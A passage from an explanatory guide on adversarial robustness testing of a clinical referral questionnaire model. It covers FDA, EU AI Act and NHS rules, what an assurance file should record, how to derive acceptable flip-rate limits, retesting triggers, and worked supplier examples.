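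The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software that counts as a device. In England, two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software, also require a hazard record and a documented safety case. They leave the choice of tests to those organisations.

| Rule | Binding? | What it covers | Does it require realistic changes? |
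|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Yes, for internet-capable devices that need authorisation | Security in general | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | No | Malformed inputs, misuse and break-ins | No |
| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | No | Model evasion and foreseeable changes to inputs | Partly, through the word "foreseeable" |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Yes, but not yet in application for medical devices | Errors and adversarial examples | No |
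| Device regulations and NHS standards (UK) | Yes | Hazards in general | No |
| AAMI SW96 | No | Security risks in general | No |

### What to record

The file should begin with a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, unlike "The model is robust." The claim should give the software version, the patients, the permitted changes and the highest acceptable percentage of flips. For the five-question referral tool, it could be: "Of the patients whom version 3.2 correctly refers, no more than 16% will lose their referral if they change up to two answers by one step each."

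The next entry lists the people who could change the inputs and gives the reason for leaving anyone out. For example, the tester can leave out hospital coders if the tool takes nothing from coded records. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers to state the assumptions behind their analysis of security threats.

For each domain constraint, the assurance file should name the clinician who approved it and record the date and any disagreement. The developer shouldn't have the final say on these constraints, because tight ones make the model look better. The file should also give the share of real records that the constraints reject, overall and for groups of patients whose records are often unusual, such as very old people.

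For the search, the file should record the attack, its settings and the query budget (the number of model outputs the tester used per patient). It should also show that the search found a flip the tester already knew about. FDA recommends hiding test data from the model's developers and recording which version of the device produced each patient's result, and both precautions make sense here too.

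The file should report missed patients and false alarms separately, with raw counts for one changed answer, two changed answers and so on. FDA's draft guidance on AI recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and other relevant factors. FDA accepts groups too small for firm conclusions unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. A questionnaire also needs separate results for each language and for forms filled in by a relative.

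The assurance file should then state the estimated harm, the remedies, the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted that risk. FDA suggests that a study of a decision aid may need to measure how well clinicians perform with it. The supplier can use the same study to measure how many of the tool's mistakes clinicians catch.

### When to test again

The FDA recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as every year. But it considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. Retraining a model often leaves both the same, yet it can alter every patient's score. A supplier who follows only the cybersecurity guidance could retrain the model and keep relying on robustness tests of the old version.

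The assurance file should have its own list of changes that require the tester to repeat the attack. These are any retraining, any change to the decision threshold, the questions or the checks on patients' answers, and any new language or group of patients. Some suppliers ask FDA to authorise planned updates in advance under a predetermined change control plan. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A supplier could make the attack one of the tests that each planned update has to pass.

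Patients' behaviour can also change while the software stays the same. In the AI draft, FDA suggests monitoring for shifts in input data and in how people use a device. For a questionnaire, one warning sign is a cluster of scores just above the threshold. If 200 of every 10,000 patients scored there in January and 350 did in June, while the number just below fell, people may have learned which answers put them over the threshold. The service should investigate before the next annual test.

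### Setting an acceptance limit

FDA recommends that manufacturers set clinically justified criteria for success and failure before a study, but it gives no figure for robustness. A service can work backwards from the number of extra missed patients it is willing to accept:

highest acceptable flip rate = acceptable extra misses / (flagged patients × share who understate × share not caught)

In the earlier example of 10,000 respondents, the model flagged 360 high-risk patients, and clinicians failed to catch 75% of the mistakes. Suppose the service will accept four extra missed patients. The acceptable flip rate then depends heavily on how many people understate their answers:

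| Share who understate | Highest acceptable flip rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% |
| 9% | 16% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 100% | 1.5% |

The service must be able to defend both the limit of four patients in 10,000 and the share it chooses. One way to defend the limit is to compare it with the tool's benefit. If clinicians using the old paper form missed 88 high-risk patients in 10,000, and clinicians using the tool miss 68, the tool prevents 20 misses. A limit of four means that false answers can cancel at most a fifth of that benefit. The service should also work out the yearly total. At 100,000 forms a year, the limit allows 40 patients, and if 1% of them died because of the delay, there would be about one such death every two and a half years. Clinicians and patients should agree to that figure before anyone sees the results.

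It's safer to use the top of the plausible range for the share who understate. In the earlier check of 200 high-risk patients, the top of the range was about 9%, which gives a limit of 16%. A service that used the 5% it observed would allow nearly twice as many flips.

This calculation suits honest mistakes and occasional lies better than organised manipulation. In its cybersecurity guidance, FDA says that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data. It asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, and warns that this is likely to get easier over a device's life. It also points out that a fault ordinary users meet only occasionally can become much more serious when someone triggers it repeatedly on purpose. The last row of the table is therefore the prudent choice if the form controls access to a drug that nearly every applicant wants.

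False alarms need their own limit. Suppose the service can handle 40 extra unneeded referrals per 10,000 respondents. If 9% of the 8,595 people whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged exaggerate, and clinicians miss 75% of the resulting mistakes, the highest acceptable flip rate is about 7%.

The measured rate has to be below the limit by more than chance could explain. If 48 of 400 tested patients lose their referral, the measured rate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15.6%. That is still below the 16% limit, so the tool passes. If 12 of 100 lose their referral, the measured rate is also 12%, but the true rate could be nearly 20%, so the tool fails until the supplier tests more patients.

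### A passing entry and a failing entry

Both entries below are invented. They describe two suppliers' versions of the five-question referral tool.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With up to two answers changed by one step, at most 16% of correctly referred patients lose their referral and at most 7% of others gain one | The model is robust to adversarial attack |
| People considered | Patients and relatives; age comes from the record | Hackers |
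| Rules | 9, approved by two named family doctors | 60, written by the developer |
| Real records rejected | 0.4%, and 0.9% among people over 80 | Not measured; the hospital later found 14% |
| Search | Every permitted record, at most 20 per patient | One gradient attack with an ε of 0.1 on inputs from −1 to 1; impossible answers counted as failed attacks |
| Referrals lost | One answer: 12 of 400. Two answers: 48 of 400 | 2% flipped, directions not separated |
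| Referrals gained | One answer: 5 of 400. Two answers: 16 of 400 | Not reported |
| Search without the rules | 55 of 400 lost their referral; all 7 extra flips used answers that the form refuses | Not run |
| Worst result in any group | 9 of 50 people who answered in a second language | Not reported |
| Estimated harm | 2.9 extra missed patients per 10,000 if 9% understate | "Low" |
| Remedy | Telephone interviews for people who answer in a second language | None |
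| Remaining risk | Three changed answers cost 92 of 400 their referral; the medical director accepted this | None stated |
| Next test | After any change listed in the file, or within a year | "As needed" |
| Decision | Pass | Fail |

Supplier B's 2% flip rate doesn't measure what happens when patients answer differently. An ε of 0.1 is too small to change any answer on this form, so the flips must have come from changing people's ages by about three years. A buyer who compared only the headline figures would choose Supplier B's tool because its flip rate is lower.

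Supplier A's tool passes only for the claim in its file. Its result would not justify using the form to ration a drug, because far more applicants would have a reason to lie and could change more than two answers.

### Attacks outside the rules

A constrained test can miss a possible attack because its rules exclude it. A rule may be wrong, or a record may reach the model by a route that skips the form's checks, such as a transfer from another hospital. The file should therefore include a second run with the rules switched off but the same limit on how many answers can change.

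The tester then examines every patient whose decision flipped only in the second run. If the live system rejects the altered record, the flip doesn't count. If a clinician can describe a real patient who would give those answers, the rule is wrong and the flip counts in the main result. If no such patient could exist but the system accepts the record, the supplier has to fix the input check.

Supplier A's result depends on this check. If three of the seven extra flips had turned out to be possible, the count would have risen to 51 of 400. The true rate could then have been as high as 16.4%, and the tool would have failed.

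But the second run can't replace the first. When a form is short enough to list every record, switching off the rules can only add flips. When a record is too long for that, a search with the rules off may miss most of the realistic flips, as happened in Zeng and colleagues' tests on loan data.

### Who should run the tests

Few small hospitals employ anyone who could write a constraint-aware attack, and many have no access to the model. The supplier should run the main test, since it has the model and can spread the cost over all its customers. A hospital can make the completed assurance file a condition of purchase, which is especially important for tools that the FDA doesn't review.

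A supplier that tests its own product has an interest in the result. For penetration tests, the FDA recommends stating who did the testing and how independent they were from the developers. It says outside testers may sometimes be necessary, in which case manufacturers should provide the testers' original report. Buyers can ask for the same disclosures for robustness tests. Hospitals that use the same tool could share the cost of one independent test through a regional health authority or a university.

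The hospital has to do some of the work itself, because the supplier doesn't know the hospital's patients or staff. It can run the supplier's rules on its own past records and count how many records the rules reject. It can compare a sample of forms with patients' records to estimate how many people understate their answers. It can also find out how often its nurses catch a mistake. None of this requires a machine-learning specialist.

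A hospital can also do a small check of the tool itself. Two staff members could take 60 past forms from patients the tool referred, change two answers on each by one step, and enter them into a test copy. If seven patients lost their referral, the true rate for those changes could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%, a range too wide to confirm a limit of 16%. If 25 lost it, the hospital would have good reason to reject the supplier's figure. If a supplier won't provide either the file or a test copy, the hospital can still use the tool to help a clinician who questions the patient directly, but it shouldn't let the score decide who gets care.
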